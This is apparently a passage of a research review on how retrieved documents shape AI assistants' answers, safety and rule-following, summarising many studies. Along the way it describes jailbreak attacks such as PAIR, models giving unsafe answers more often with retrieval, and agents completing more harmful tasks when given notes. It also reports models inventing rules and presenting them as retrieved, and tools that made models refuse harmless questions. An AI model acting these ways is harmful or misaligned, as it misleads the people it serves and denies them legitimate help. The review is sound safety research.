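
When the model was right and the document wrong, Claude Opus gave the document's answer 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. These are 2024 models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the models were least likely to accept blatant falsehoods, and Luo and colleagues found the same with the 2026 models they tested.

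This gives some protection against absurd planted claims, but it could also make the assistant doubt a true correction that looks like a mistake. If a shop extends its return period from 30 days to 3,000 as a publicity stunt, the assistant may doubt the official page. It would not doubt planted text that changes 30 days to 45.

Models also followed documents less often when they were more confident in their own answers. For every 10 percentage points of probability a model added to its own answer, it followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used this to build a simple correction that generates one answer with the document and one without, then keeps the one in which the model is more confident relative to its usual confidence. For GPT-4o, this cut errors from following a wrong document by about two thirds, but quadrupled errors from ignoring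 a correct one, from 2.1% to 8.5%. The correction was worthwhile on a test set full of deliberately wrong documents, but it would probably make an assistant worse if its operator's pages were nearly always right.

Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as any of this. GPT-4 followed the document more when strictly instructed to rely on it than when invited to use its own judgment. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement fixed and changed only how they phrased the question, for instance by starting the answer with "Of course". In the most sensitive model, this changed how often the model gave the answer it had learned in training by at least 80 percentage points. They also found that how well known a fact was had no effect in two of the larger models they tested, so the finding that models are less likely to follow documents that contradict well-known facts does not hold everywhere.

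### What happens inside the model

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) gave every head two scores, one for how much it contributed to the answer the model learned in training and one for how much it contributed to the document's answer. It called the top 5% on the first score memory heads and the top 5% on the second context heads, and claimed that the two kinds may play mutually exclusive roles when the answers conflict. If so, anyone with access to the model could make it follow documents by switching off its memory heads.

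An attention head's role can change with how the contradiction is written. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) asked Gemma, a small open model, about capital cities. They first contradicted the model with a single sentence and picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false capital. When a fluent paragraph made the false claim instead, removing two of these four heads lowered that probability. Removing one of them raised the probability by 13 points with the single sentence and lowered it by 17 with the paragraph.

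This is probably because a head works on the output of earlier layers, which changes with the wording. Removing a head also changes the input of every later head, so changes that help individually can cancel out when combined. Li and colleagues tried to restore the answer a model had learned in training when it was given a fluent false paragraph. The probability of the learned answer rose from 3% without intervention to 12% when they intervened on the best component and 24% with the best three, but fell to 14% with the best ten.

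Their own method uses only the attention heads that help under every kind of conflict they tested, and it runs the model twice. The first run records those heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them. Because the first run is unmodified, changing one head cannot corrupt what the method adds at the next. This worked considerably better than switching heads off.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, do without individual heads. They record the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last word of the prompt. They average it over many questions asked alone, and again over the same questions with a contradicting passage, and subtract:

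v = average state without the passage − average state with it

The researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction v to its state h at one layer, giving h + αv. A positive α favours the trained answer, and a negative α favours the document's answer. On one benchmark, steering towards training raised the share of trained answers from 33% to 81% in Gemma-2-9B, but only from 47% to 55% in Qwen3-8B. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards the document raised the share of document answers from 49% to 56%. The same direction also improved the use of retrieved documents on harder tasks, which suggests that its effect is not limited to simple questions.

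The control is still partial, and the main tests used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The control also requires access to the model's internals, which many operators do not have.

### Which facts an operator can expect to control

Most of these experiments used documents that contradict facts the model had learned, whereas an ordinary corpus mainly supplies facts it had not learned. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o about news, it answered 9% of questions correctly without a document and 97% with the correct document. Similarly, a model may have been trained on many shops' returns policies, but these give it little basis for predicting the policy of a particular shop.

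In the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reported that documents influenced models less on facts that change regularly than on facts that never change. This is a problem for operators, who mostly need to correct facts that have changed since training. Jeripity Venkata used how often editors had revised each subject's entry in the database Wikidata to estimate how often facts change, and found no similar effect, but few of the PopQA facts change at all. Lewis and colleagues' experiment with two editions of Wikipedia suggests that documents can correct changed facts, although they had trained their model to rely on retrieved passages.

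Augenstein also warns that invented contradictions exaggerate how often models reject documents. Such contradictions are rare in the text that real searches retrieve. With real documents, models made more use of direct, assertive passages and were less faithful to long ones, so an operator's correction may work better in a short page that states it plainly.

How far a model should trust its documents depends on how good they are. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) treats the choice as a problem in Bayesian probability. Let π be the share of disagreements in which the document is right and the model wrong, assuming that one of them is right. Then

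odds that the document is right = π / (1 − π) × strength of the evidence for it

Suppose the prior probability π that a document is right is 95% in a carefully kept corpus, and the model's confidence favours its own answer 5 to 1. The odds for the document are then 19 × 1/5, or 3.8 to 1, so the assistant should follow it. If π is 60% for pages from the open web, the odds are 1.5 × 1/5, or 0.3 to 1, and the assistant should keep its trained answer. The disagreement alone does not favour either side. Good curation raises π, but the model cannot detect how carefully someone chose the pages, so the paper's method lets the user set π.

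An operator who controls the documents can therefore strongly influence the facts an assistant states. Recent models usually repeat the claims in a clear and plausible passage, even when it contradicts a correct answer they could have given without it. This influence is weaker when training has made the model confident, and weaker still when the task or the instructions encourage it to use what it already knows. These experiments do not establish that documents have as much influence over what an assistant refuses to do.

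## Experiments on safety when the documents are harmless

Keeping every dangerous page out of a corpus may not make an assistant safe, even though an assistant that has to answer from harmless passages alone should have nothing harmful to report. An and colleagues asked eleven models each harmful question with and without the Wikipedia passages. Eight of the models behaved very differently with the passages, and usually worse.

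Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without passages and 9.2% with them. Its unsafe answers covered 7 of 16 risk categories without passages and all 16 with them. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well as the passages made almost no difference.

Some of the passages were themselves a problem, since Wikipedia describes famous malware in some detail. To separate these out, An and colleagues had two models check each set of five passages, and counted the set as unsafe if both models flagged the same passage. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. With the other 94.7%, Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time. With the unsafe sets it did so 31.5% of the time, and the two rates combine to give the total:

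0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

If the operator deleted every unsafe passage and the affected questions then had the same rate as the rest, the overall rate would fall from 9.2% to 7.9%. This would remove only 1.3 of the 8.9 percentage points that retrieval had added.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe passages and found two patterns. In some answers, the model put harmless text to a harmful use. For example, one passage explained why people deny climate change and how to answer them, and the model used it to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. No sensible filter would reject that passage. In other answers, the model added harmful information from its training, although it was instructed to use only the documents.

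They suspect that safety training taught the models to refuse bare questions, but that summarising sources is too different a task for the training to carry over. Once a model starts to answer, it adds whatever else it knows. This explanation is a guess from reading examples, but it fits their finding that a single passage was enough to change a model's behaviour. Adding more passages made the models more likely to answer.

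Although retrieval weakened the models in some ways, it interfered with one kind of attack. An and colleagues also used an automated search to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer questions it normally refused. Most strings that worked without retrieved passages stopped working when passages were added.

### The passages compared with the model

The same data allow a rough comparison between changing the passages and changing the model. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the eleven models.

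| Model | No passages | Safe passages | Unsafe passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the levels are history. The comparison between columns and rows is more likely to have lasted.

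With safe passages, the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 0.7% for Claude to 36.7% for Zephyr, a gap of 36 points. Switching from safe to unsafe passages raised Llama-3-8B's rate by about 24 points. Odds are a fairer measure because a rate near zero cannot fall much further. Replacing Claude with Zephyr multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about 80, while replacing safe passages with unsafe ones multiplied Llama-3-8B's odds by about 5. Across all eleven models, unsafe passages multiplied the odds by 4 to 10.

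Zephyr is an extreme case, because its developers built it from a Mistral model and removed the safety training. But the odds for GPT-4o were about 18 times those for Claude, and an operator in 2024 might well have been choosing between those two. Claude with unsafe passages was slightly safer than Llama-3-8B with safe ones.

The effect of the passages is also less certain than the effect of the model. Every model answered the same questions, but the unsafe passages appeared for only some questions, many of them about malware. Part of the fivefold increase may therefore come from the questions rather than the passages.

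Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, because safe passages slightly lowered its rate of unsafe responses. An and colleagues' explanation is that the model was poor at using the passages. When they gave it harmless questions along with passages that contained the answers, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the passages were irrelevant. An operator who chose it for its safety record would have had an assistant that often failed to answer harmless questions.

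The definition of "unsafe" matters too. Without retrieval, Llama-3-8B did worst on malware, tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law. An and colleagues point out that answering legal questions may be proper for an assistant whose corpus consists of statutes. The shop from the earlier sections would not want its help assistant to answer them, but that is a decision about the assistant's job, which the documents don't determine.

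### Passages with and without the answer

In that study, the passages came from a keyword search, so their content varied from question to question. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the passages themselves. They started from Wikipedia articles that contain potentially dangerous details and had a model write questions that those articles answer. They then put 346 of these questions to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random articles on subjects such as gardening. A separate model checked that the same-topic articles did not reveal the answer.

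The table shows how often each model gave the specific harmful information that the question asked for.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
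| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Replacing the article that held the answer with related articles cut the average from 66% to 12%, which is lower than the 17% for models with no documents. Removing the right page works very well for questions like these, but it is hard to know which page to remove, because all these articles came from Wikipedia, which many operators would include in a corpus without further review.

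These figures measure accuracy, and accurate answers are not always harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three other models judge harm, and counted an answer as harmful if at least two of them flagged it. The harm rates were lower than the accuracy rates because the judges did not flag some accurate answers, including some that described historical events and some that came with a note that they were for education only. Indira Saravanan and Fraser thought the judges should have flagged many of the historical descriptions.

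All five models gave their most harmful answers when they had the article containing the answer. With related articles instead, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as with no documents, or less so. Phi was slightly more harmful but still very safe. Only Qwen became clearly more harmful.

Qwen's accuracy rose only from 15.9% to 17.3% between these two conditions. The related articles seem to have made it more likely to answer without giving it much useful information. It refused one question when it had no documents. When given related articles, it noted that they did not contain the answer and then answered from its training, as An and colleagues had described.

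Random articles made every model safer than it was with no documents, so a longer context alone doesn't explain the harm. But the only reason given in many of the refusals was that the documents lacked the requested information. Such refusals give no protection once someone adds a page that contains it.

The models best at using documents were not the most dangerous. Phi correctly answered the largest share of harmless questions when it had the right document (91.9%), and it answered the smallest share of harmful ones (41.0%). Ministral scored 84.4% on the harmless questions and 90.7% on the harmful ones. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but Phi shows that a model can be safer without sharing Gemma-7B's weakness at using documents.

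### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that documents with harmful content make every model more harmful. In both, the models that were safest without documents also tended to be safest with them. The exception is again Qwen, which ranked third of five without documents and last when it had the answer or related articles.

Two studies reached different results on whether harmless documents make models' answers less safe. An and colleagues found that nine of eleven models gave unsafe answers more often with safe passages than with no passages, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase in only one of five models.

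The questions are probably the main reason. Each question in the newer study asks for a specific fact, which a related article cannot supply. The study leaves out requests to write harmful material, as well as legal and medical advice. The older study includes writing requests, such as the speech on climate change, and a model can use harmless text to fulfil them. If this is right, a clean corpus is better at preventing an assistant from leaking a specific fact than from writing harmful material.

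The two studies also define a harmless passage differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a question only if the check found not even a partial answer in the related articles. An and colleagues called a passage safe unless two models both flagged it, so some of their safe passages may have contained useful details.

The difference in judges probably explains less. An and colleagues used a single judge model, Llama Guard 2, and judges can differ widely. In the newer study, three judges flagged 14.8%, 0.2% and 16.2% of the same answers to questions about fraud. However, the results followed roughly the same pattern across the four conditions with all three, so a different judge would probably change the size of an effect more than its direction.

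The two studies had no models in common. The newer one tested only small open models because putting its questions to commercial models would have broken their terms of service. Running both sets of questions on the same models would show how much of the disagreement between their results comes from the questions.

### Pages that argue against the request

An operator who adds pages warning of a request's dangers can make a model more willing to answer it, as Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests, rated each page by whether it opposed the request or helped with it, and gave the pages to eight open models. Pages that opposed the request increased harmful compliance by 25% on average, compared with no page. These pages did not contain the harmful content, so it came from the models' training.

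Differences in models and scoring may explain why this result seems to contradict the four-condition study, in which most models were no worse with related articles. Four of the eight models here belong to the same Qwen family as the one model that got worse in that study, so they may account for much of the average. Nawal and colleagues also rated harm from 1 to 5, which picks up answers that partly comply, while the other study sorted answers into harmful and not harmful.

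The average harm score also depended on how the page reached the model. It was 2.47 when the prompt already contained the page, 2.66 when a single message told the model to fetch the page and then carry out the request, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page before seeing the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues think a model is more likely to finish a task once it has begun it by fetching a page. An operator can separate the fetch from the request without changing the corpus, although the effect is small.

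Both effects were strongest when the page was relevant to the request. Curation can therefore do little about them, because an assistant retrieves pages for their relevance.

### Wikipedia compared with the open web

Restricting an assistant to a trusted source is one of the simplest forms of curation. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They built agents from five small models, including GPT-4o-mini, and let them search either Wikipedia or the open web. They gave the agents four sets of prompts, two designed to bring out social bias and two of harmful requests.

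Without retrieval, the models refused an average of 87% of the prompts. With Wikipedia they refused 66%, and with the open web 63%. A web agent built with different software refused 64%. Yu and colleagues describe a steady decline in safety as access widens, but nearly all of the decline in these averages came at the first step, from no retrieval to Wikipedia. Using Wikipedia instead of the open web avoided about 3 points of a drop of more than 20.

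The results for bias were similar. One set of prompts invites the model to stereotype people, for example by guessing from their ages who has the worse memory. On a five-point scale where higher scores mean less stereotyping, the models averaged 4.4 without retrieval, 3.1 with Wikipedia and 3.2 with the web.

Yu and colleagues then varied the search, using one of the models with Wikipedia. Retrieving a single document caused most of the decline in safety, and retrieving ten at each of four steps added little. Improving the search so that it found the right documents 50% of the time instead of 17% often helped slightly but did not restore the model's safety. On harmless prompts, retrieval made no significant difference to safety.

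These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the documents, because turning a model into an agent also changes its instructions. An agent is told to search, read and summarise, and these instructions alone may make it less likely to refuse. Instructions can also increase refusals. When Yu and colleagues told the Wikipedia agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and again before answering, refusals rose from 66% to 75%. That recovered a little under half of the loss, with no change to the corpus.

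Training can have a larger effect. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the models they were built on, and up to three times as often after further training that rewarded only correct answers. The researchers then trained agents on a mixture of ordinary questions and harmful requests. On the harmful requests, the training rewarded answers that were both safe and helpful, rewarded safe search queries and penalised unsafe ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut harmful answers by more than 90% while leaving performance on ordinary questions about the same.

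### Records of harmless work

Some agents keep notes on tasks they have completed and retrieve them when a similar task comes up. Nobody designed the resulting corpus, and the notes are usually harmless. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on harmful tasks after they had built up notes from harmless tasks only. On all three benchmarks, every model carried out more of the harmful tasks with the notes than without them. On a benchmark of harmful tasks in a web browser, the share carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

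To check whether the extra text alone was responsible, the researchers repeated the test with a slightly different way of collecting notes. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the notes. It fell to 38%, almost the same as its rate with neither, when they replaced the notes with an equal length of extra instructions. Claude's rate similarly fell from 22% back to 17%. So the content of the notes made the difference. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to notes on completed tasks describing how to proceed and never when to stop.

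Adding notes in which the agent had refused a harmful task largely stopped the decline, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. Unlike most of the other experiments here, this one shows how an operator can make the assistant safer by changing the documents.

### When the model never learned the subject

Much of the harm so far has come from what the models learned in training. A developer could try to prevent this by leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. The models did poorly on questions about biological threats but about as well on everything else as models trained on unfiltered data. They still did poorly on the subject after further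 training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

The researchers then tested whether these models could use the missing knowledge if a document supplied it. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Leaving a subject out of training therefore did not prevent a model from answering questions about it using a document it was given.

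Another technique, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models fail even when they were given the answer. But no combination of defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

For an operator, this is close to the reverse of what An and colleagues found. Their models already had the knowledge, so a clean corpus could not stop them from revealing it. A model that lacks the knowledge depends on its documents for it, so whoever controls the documents has much more control over what the model can reveal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using this dependence by keeping sensitive material in a database that the model can search only for trusted users.

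The multiple-choice format may exaggerate how well such a model can use a document, since picking an answer from an abstract requires little understanding. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data word by word instead of document by document. Their largest model had about the medical ability of an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When asked health questions, it produced fluent nonsense, in one case describing bone cysts as bacteria. A model that knows this little might still copy a correct sentence from a document but have trouble explaining it or applying it to someone's case.

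An operator who rents a general-purpose assistant gets one that has read widely, including on subjects the operator would rather it left alone.

### True documents that take one side

Documents can also change an assistant's opinions without containing anything false or dangerous. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 210 controversial questions that have no generally accepted answer. They added documents to the corpus that were factually correct but argued for only one side. A separate model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, and the researchers averaged the scores. For example, an assistant that supports 50 proposals out of 100, opposes 20 and is neutral on 30 scores (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.3.

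When the added documents made up an average of 19% of those on a topic, all four models tested shifted towards the side the documents favoured. The shift grew with each increase in that share. The researchers added these documents on purpose, but an operator could produce the same imbalance by accident, for instance by taking most of its pages from one industry body. Fact-checking would not reveal the problem, because every statement might be true.

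The conversation itself can also change an assistant's opinions. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models changed their position on political questions when the conversation included an argument for the other side. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that loaded wording alone shifted the answers of ten models on political topics in the US, the UK and Australia. Models also moved towards the user's views when the user stated a political ideology. Two customers who phrase the same question differently may therefore get different opinions even if the assistant retrieves the same pages for both.

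To counter one-sided documents, Yang and colleagues put a small program between the retriever and the model. It sorts 20 candidate documents by the side they take, then passes on two that support the proposal, two that oppose it and one that is neutral. They also instruct the model to avoid bias. This setup moved the average score 0.11 to 0.35 closer to zero, depending on how many one-sided documents the corpus held and which side they took. Moving 35 answers in 100 from support to neutral would change the score by 0.35. In a test across the four models, a slight lean of about 0.05 remained when the added documents were supportive.

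The program can select only from what the retriever finds, so the corpus has to include good pages from both sides. The program also treats an even split as the correct result. That is reasonable for the questions in this test, but it would be misleading on a question such as whether vaccines cause autism, where the evidence supports only one answer, so the operator still has to decide which questions are open.

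## Experiments that put rules into the retrieved text

An operator who does not want the shop's assistant to give legal advice could put that rule in a document for the system to retrieve. Policies, precedents and worked cases are meant to change the assistant's conduct, unlike most of the documents discussed so far, which changed it by accident.

Researchers have tried three ways of giving a model a policy. In one, ordinary code searches a store of rules for the closest matches to each question and adds them to the system instructions, the text in which the operator tells the model how to behave. The model then answers the question, but it plays no part in selecting the rules.

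Another approach is to give the model a look-up tool. The system instructions mention only that a policy store exists. If the model suspects a problem with a question, it writes a search request and pauses while code runs the search. It then reads the retrieved rules, decides whether they apply, and answers.

The last approach is to train the model on the policy. A model first produces answers with the policy in its context. The developer then trains the same model or another one to give similar answers without it, so the trained model doesn't need to look the policy up.

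### Fetched rules, looked-up rules and training

*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these options on three sizes of Qwen3, an open model. The store held 107 rules in 21 categories. The tests used five benchmarks of harmful requests and five of harmless questions that can sound harmful, such as how to beat one's wife at checkers. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely and of harmless questions that it refused.

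| Set-up | 4B: unsafe answers | 4B: needless refusals | 14B: unsafe answers | 14B: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety text | 34.3% | 6.0% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| One-sentence reminder | 22.2% | 12.5% | 11.3% | 14.4% |
| Look-up tool | 7.2% | 23.4% | 2.3% | 28.4% |
| Look-up tool, trained on examples | 4.0% | 16.3% | 2.4% | 17.0% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 1.1% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

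Without training, the look-up tool made the models much safer but also much more likely to refuse harmless questions. On the hardest benchmark of harmless questions, the 14B model refused 81% of them when it had the tool and 16% when it had no safety text.

Automatic fetching, which put three rules in the system instructions, gave a worse balance than the tool. Wang and colleagues found that models with fetched rules often matched harmless questions to prohibitions that did not apply. This may be partly because a search for the three closest rules always returns three, even when the question breaks none.

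Training then reduced both kinds of error. The models first imitated examples of looking up a rule and reasoning about it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded safe answers to harmful requests and useful answers to harmless ones. The method probably works less well than these results suggest, because guard models from the same family supplied the rewards and scored the final test, and the harmless training questions came from the same collection as the hardest benchmark.

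Teaching the models when to use the tool was also difficult. Before training, they sometimes invented rules and presented them as retrieved. During reinforcement learning, they increasingly chose to look rules up, but when the researchers added a small penalty for look-ups on harmless questions, the 4B model stopped looking up rules for those questions within 50 steps. Giving more weight to whichever choice was rarer kept the look-up rate steadier.

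### Working out which rules apply

A model may have the right rules in its context and still misapply them. *SafePyramid*, by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), tests this with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation comes with three versions of a policy, and the model has to list every rule that the conversation violates.

The first version has about 16 rules. The second has about 29, because it adds exceptions and conditions. For example, a shop's policy might forbid refunds on opened headsets unless they are faulty. The third has 33 rules on average, written in invented terms that the model has to learn from the policy.

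The table shows how often three models found exactly the right set of violated rules. In the "one rule at a time" rows, the researchers had already gathered the related rules the model needed for each decision.

| Model and set-up | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
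| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how well the models judge a single rule. If a model judges each rule correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 right 0.96^16 ≈ 52% of the time, and all 29 right 31% of the time. GPT-5.5's fall from 54% to 35% could therefore be due to the length of the policy alone. The invented vocabulary did cause extra trouble, since the same accuracy over 33 rules would give 26%, twice what GPT-5.5 scored.

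GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a model built to apply policies supplied in its context, improved from 2% to 42% when it judged one rule at a time and was given the related rules. An ordinary retriever might miss some of those related rules. For example, it might return the rule against refunds on opened headsets but omit the exception for faulty ones because it ranked just below the cutoff, so it would help to keep each rule and its exceptions in one chunk.

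Many of the errors came from matching words without checking what they meant in the conversation. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a chatbot for a claim the chatbot had denied or only attributed to someone else. Models also applied exceptions because of a single phrase when the rest of the conversation ruled them out. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 considerably with the invented vocabulary but hardly at all with separate rules.

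*SafePyramid* tests how well models judge other chatbots' conversations. It does not test whether models follow the rules in their own answers, which could be easier or harder than judging.

### Detailed rules and worked cases

An operator could supply examples of past decisions as well as rules. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models either a long, detailed rulebook or a short general rule with worked cases. Both prompts told the model to reason about safety before answering.

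The researchers then used PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request. Against LLaMA-3-8B, its success rate was 44% with no added prompt, 78% with the rulebook and 72% with the cases. The larger LLaMA-3-70B also became easier to attack. But the success rate against Deepthought-8B, a model trained to reason, fell from 84% to 56% with the rulebook and 48% with the cases. The rulebook made all three models less helpful on harmless questions.

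The cases worked better than the rulebook for every model, but it is less clear that rules made the LLaMA models more vulnerable. No version asked them to reason about safety without supplying any rules, so the reasoning, rather than the rules, may have made them more vulnerable. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the rules may not be the cause. Simply putting a policy in the system instructions of a smaller Llama model reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 39% to 23%.

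Jin and colleagues wrote their cases into a fixed prompt, so their study does not show whether a search would find the right precedent. The closest evidence on retrieved precedents is Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which notes on refused tasks made an agent more cautious.

### What training on the policy adds

Wu and colleagues also trained models on the policy, using two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, reads the policy and the other, the student, does not. A stronger model first invents requests that would violate the policy. The researchers keep those on which the policy changes the model's behaviour most. The student then answers each request, and training brings its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's:

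loss = Σ KL(student given the request ‖ teacher given the request and the policy)

The sum runs over the tokens of the student's answer, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from the other. The copies start out identical, so at first the loss comes entirely from the policy text. If training brought the loss to zero, adding the policy to the context would not change those answers.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate on four benchmarks was 31.5% for the original model, 19.3% with the policy in the system instructions and 7.0% after training. The trained model refused fewer harmless questions than the model with the policy in its instructions, fully answering 88.8% compared with 85.2%. The original model fully answered 94.4%. Results for the other two models followed the same pattern.

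Jin and colleagues also found that training worked better with cases than with detailed rules. Training LLaMA-3-8B on reasoning from detailed rules lowered PAIR's success rate from 44% to 38%, while training it on reasoning from cases lowered the rate to 30%. A version with reinforcement learning reached 20% without making the model refuse more harmless questions.

However, a policy trained into a model is harder to change than one written in a document. Customers may also need different combinations of policies, and each added policy doubles the number of possible combinations, so eight policies could require 2^8 = 256 models. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) avoids this by training a second network to generate a small adjustment to the model for any chosen combination. The adjusted model averaged 577 tokens per query, compared with 2,082 when the policies were in the context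 instead.

Switching off a policy did not always change what the model refused. When the violence policy was off, for example, the model still refused many violent requests because its original training had taught it to. An operator who deletes a rule from a document store could have the same problem.

Old tendencies can also survive training meant to remove them. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), Pathmanathan and Huang trained small models on larger models' reasoning about safety policies. The small models learned to reason this way but still gave some unsafe answers, and when they did, their internal states were closer to those of the original model before this training. Sampling eight answers and choosing the one whose internal states were least like the original model's reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark.

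### "Answer only from these documents"

An operator can tell the assistant to answer only from the retrieved passages and otherwise decline, instead of listing forbidden subjects. The corpus then determines which questions the assistant should answer. If it contains no legal material, for example, the assistant should decline legal questions.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested this instruction on a small Llama model. Given passages on unrelated subjects, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the same questions correctly when told to use its own knowledge. Given passages from a normal search, it answered 77.6% correctly and declined 12.2%, so the restriction also prevented some correct answers it could have given from its own knowledge. The test used only 37 different questions.

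This perfect compliance seems to conflict with the findings of An and colleagues, whose models added harmful information from their training despite a similar instruction. The difference may be that Fasolino's passages were plainly irrelevant, whereas An and colleagues retrieved theirs by searching on the question. Random articles had a similar effect in the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser. The instruction may therefore work best when the search finds nothing relevant, but an ordinary search usually finds something related to the question.

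*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this harder case with the video game Minecraft. The corpus was the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025, and 300 of the questions were about features that the wiki documented only later. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives, but the retrieved pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B answered that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that no such item existed and that it would therefore give no protection.

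The prompt allowed the 27 models to use trained knowledge, so the test measured whether they recognised a gap, not whether they obeyed a strict limit. On average, they said they lacked the answer 17% of the time without retrieval and 56% of the time with one search. After one search, they denied that the feature existed in another 14% of responses and attempted an answer in the remaining 30% or so. A shop's assistant could similarly tell a customer that a new product doesn't exist.

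When the models could search again, the rate at which they admitted that information was missing fell from 56% to 46%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one point. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer after the first search, then found a page about a similar creature and answered from that. With the extra searches, the models also received more text and were asked to assess it, so the follow-up searches may not explain the whole fall.

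Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at reporting that the corpus lacked an answer. With one search, Gemma 4 31B did so on 83% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 96% of the answerable ones. Qwen3-Next reported the lack of an answer on only 13% of the unanswerable questions. An operator can therefore gain a lot by testing several models on questions the corpus cannot answer.

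Training a model to decline unanswerable questions can also make it decline answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B, which its developers trained to answer only from retrieved documents, declined 89% of unanswerable questions but attempted only 44% of answerable ones. Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions and the corpus contains answers to 900 of them. At these rates, Trust-Align would wrongly answer or deny the premise of about 11 questions and decline about 508 answerable ones. Gemma would wrongly answer or deny the premise of about 17 and decline about 39 answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues also found that a prompt restricting ordinary models to the passages made them decline many answerable questions.

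### Resisting documents and obeying them

Suppose the shop's policy page contains an instruction never to discuss legal disputes, and a customer's review contains an instruction to recommend a rival shop. If the same search retrieves both passages, a model trained to ignore instructions in documents should ignore both. This training makes it harder for strangers to hijack the assistant, but also harder for the operator to govern it through the corpus.

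This tension is an inference from how the systems work, and none of the experiments here measures it. Wang and colleagues put the fetched rules in the system instructions, and *PolicyAlign* put its policy there too. The look-up tool experiment comes closer to testing it because the tool returned rules as search results. Those results made the models much more cautious, which shows that models can act on rules from a search. But the researchers had explained the tool's purpose in the system instructions, and they planted no hostile text in the store.

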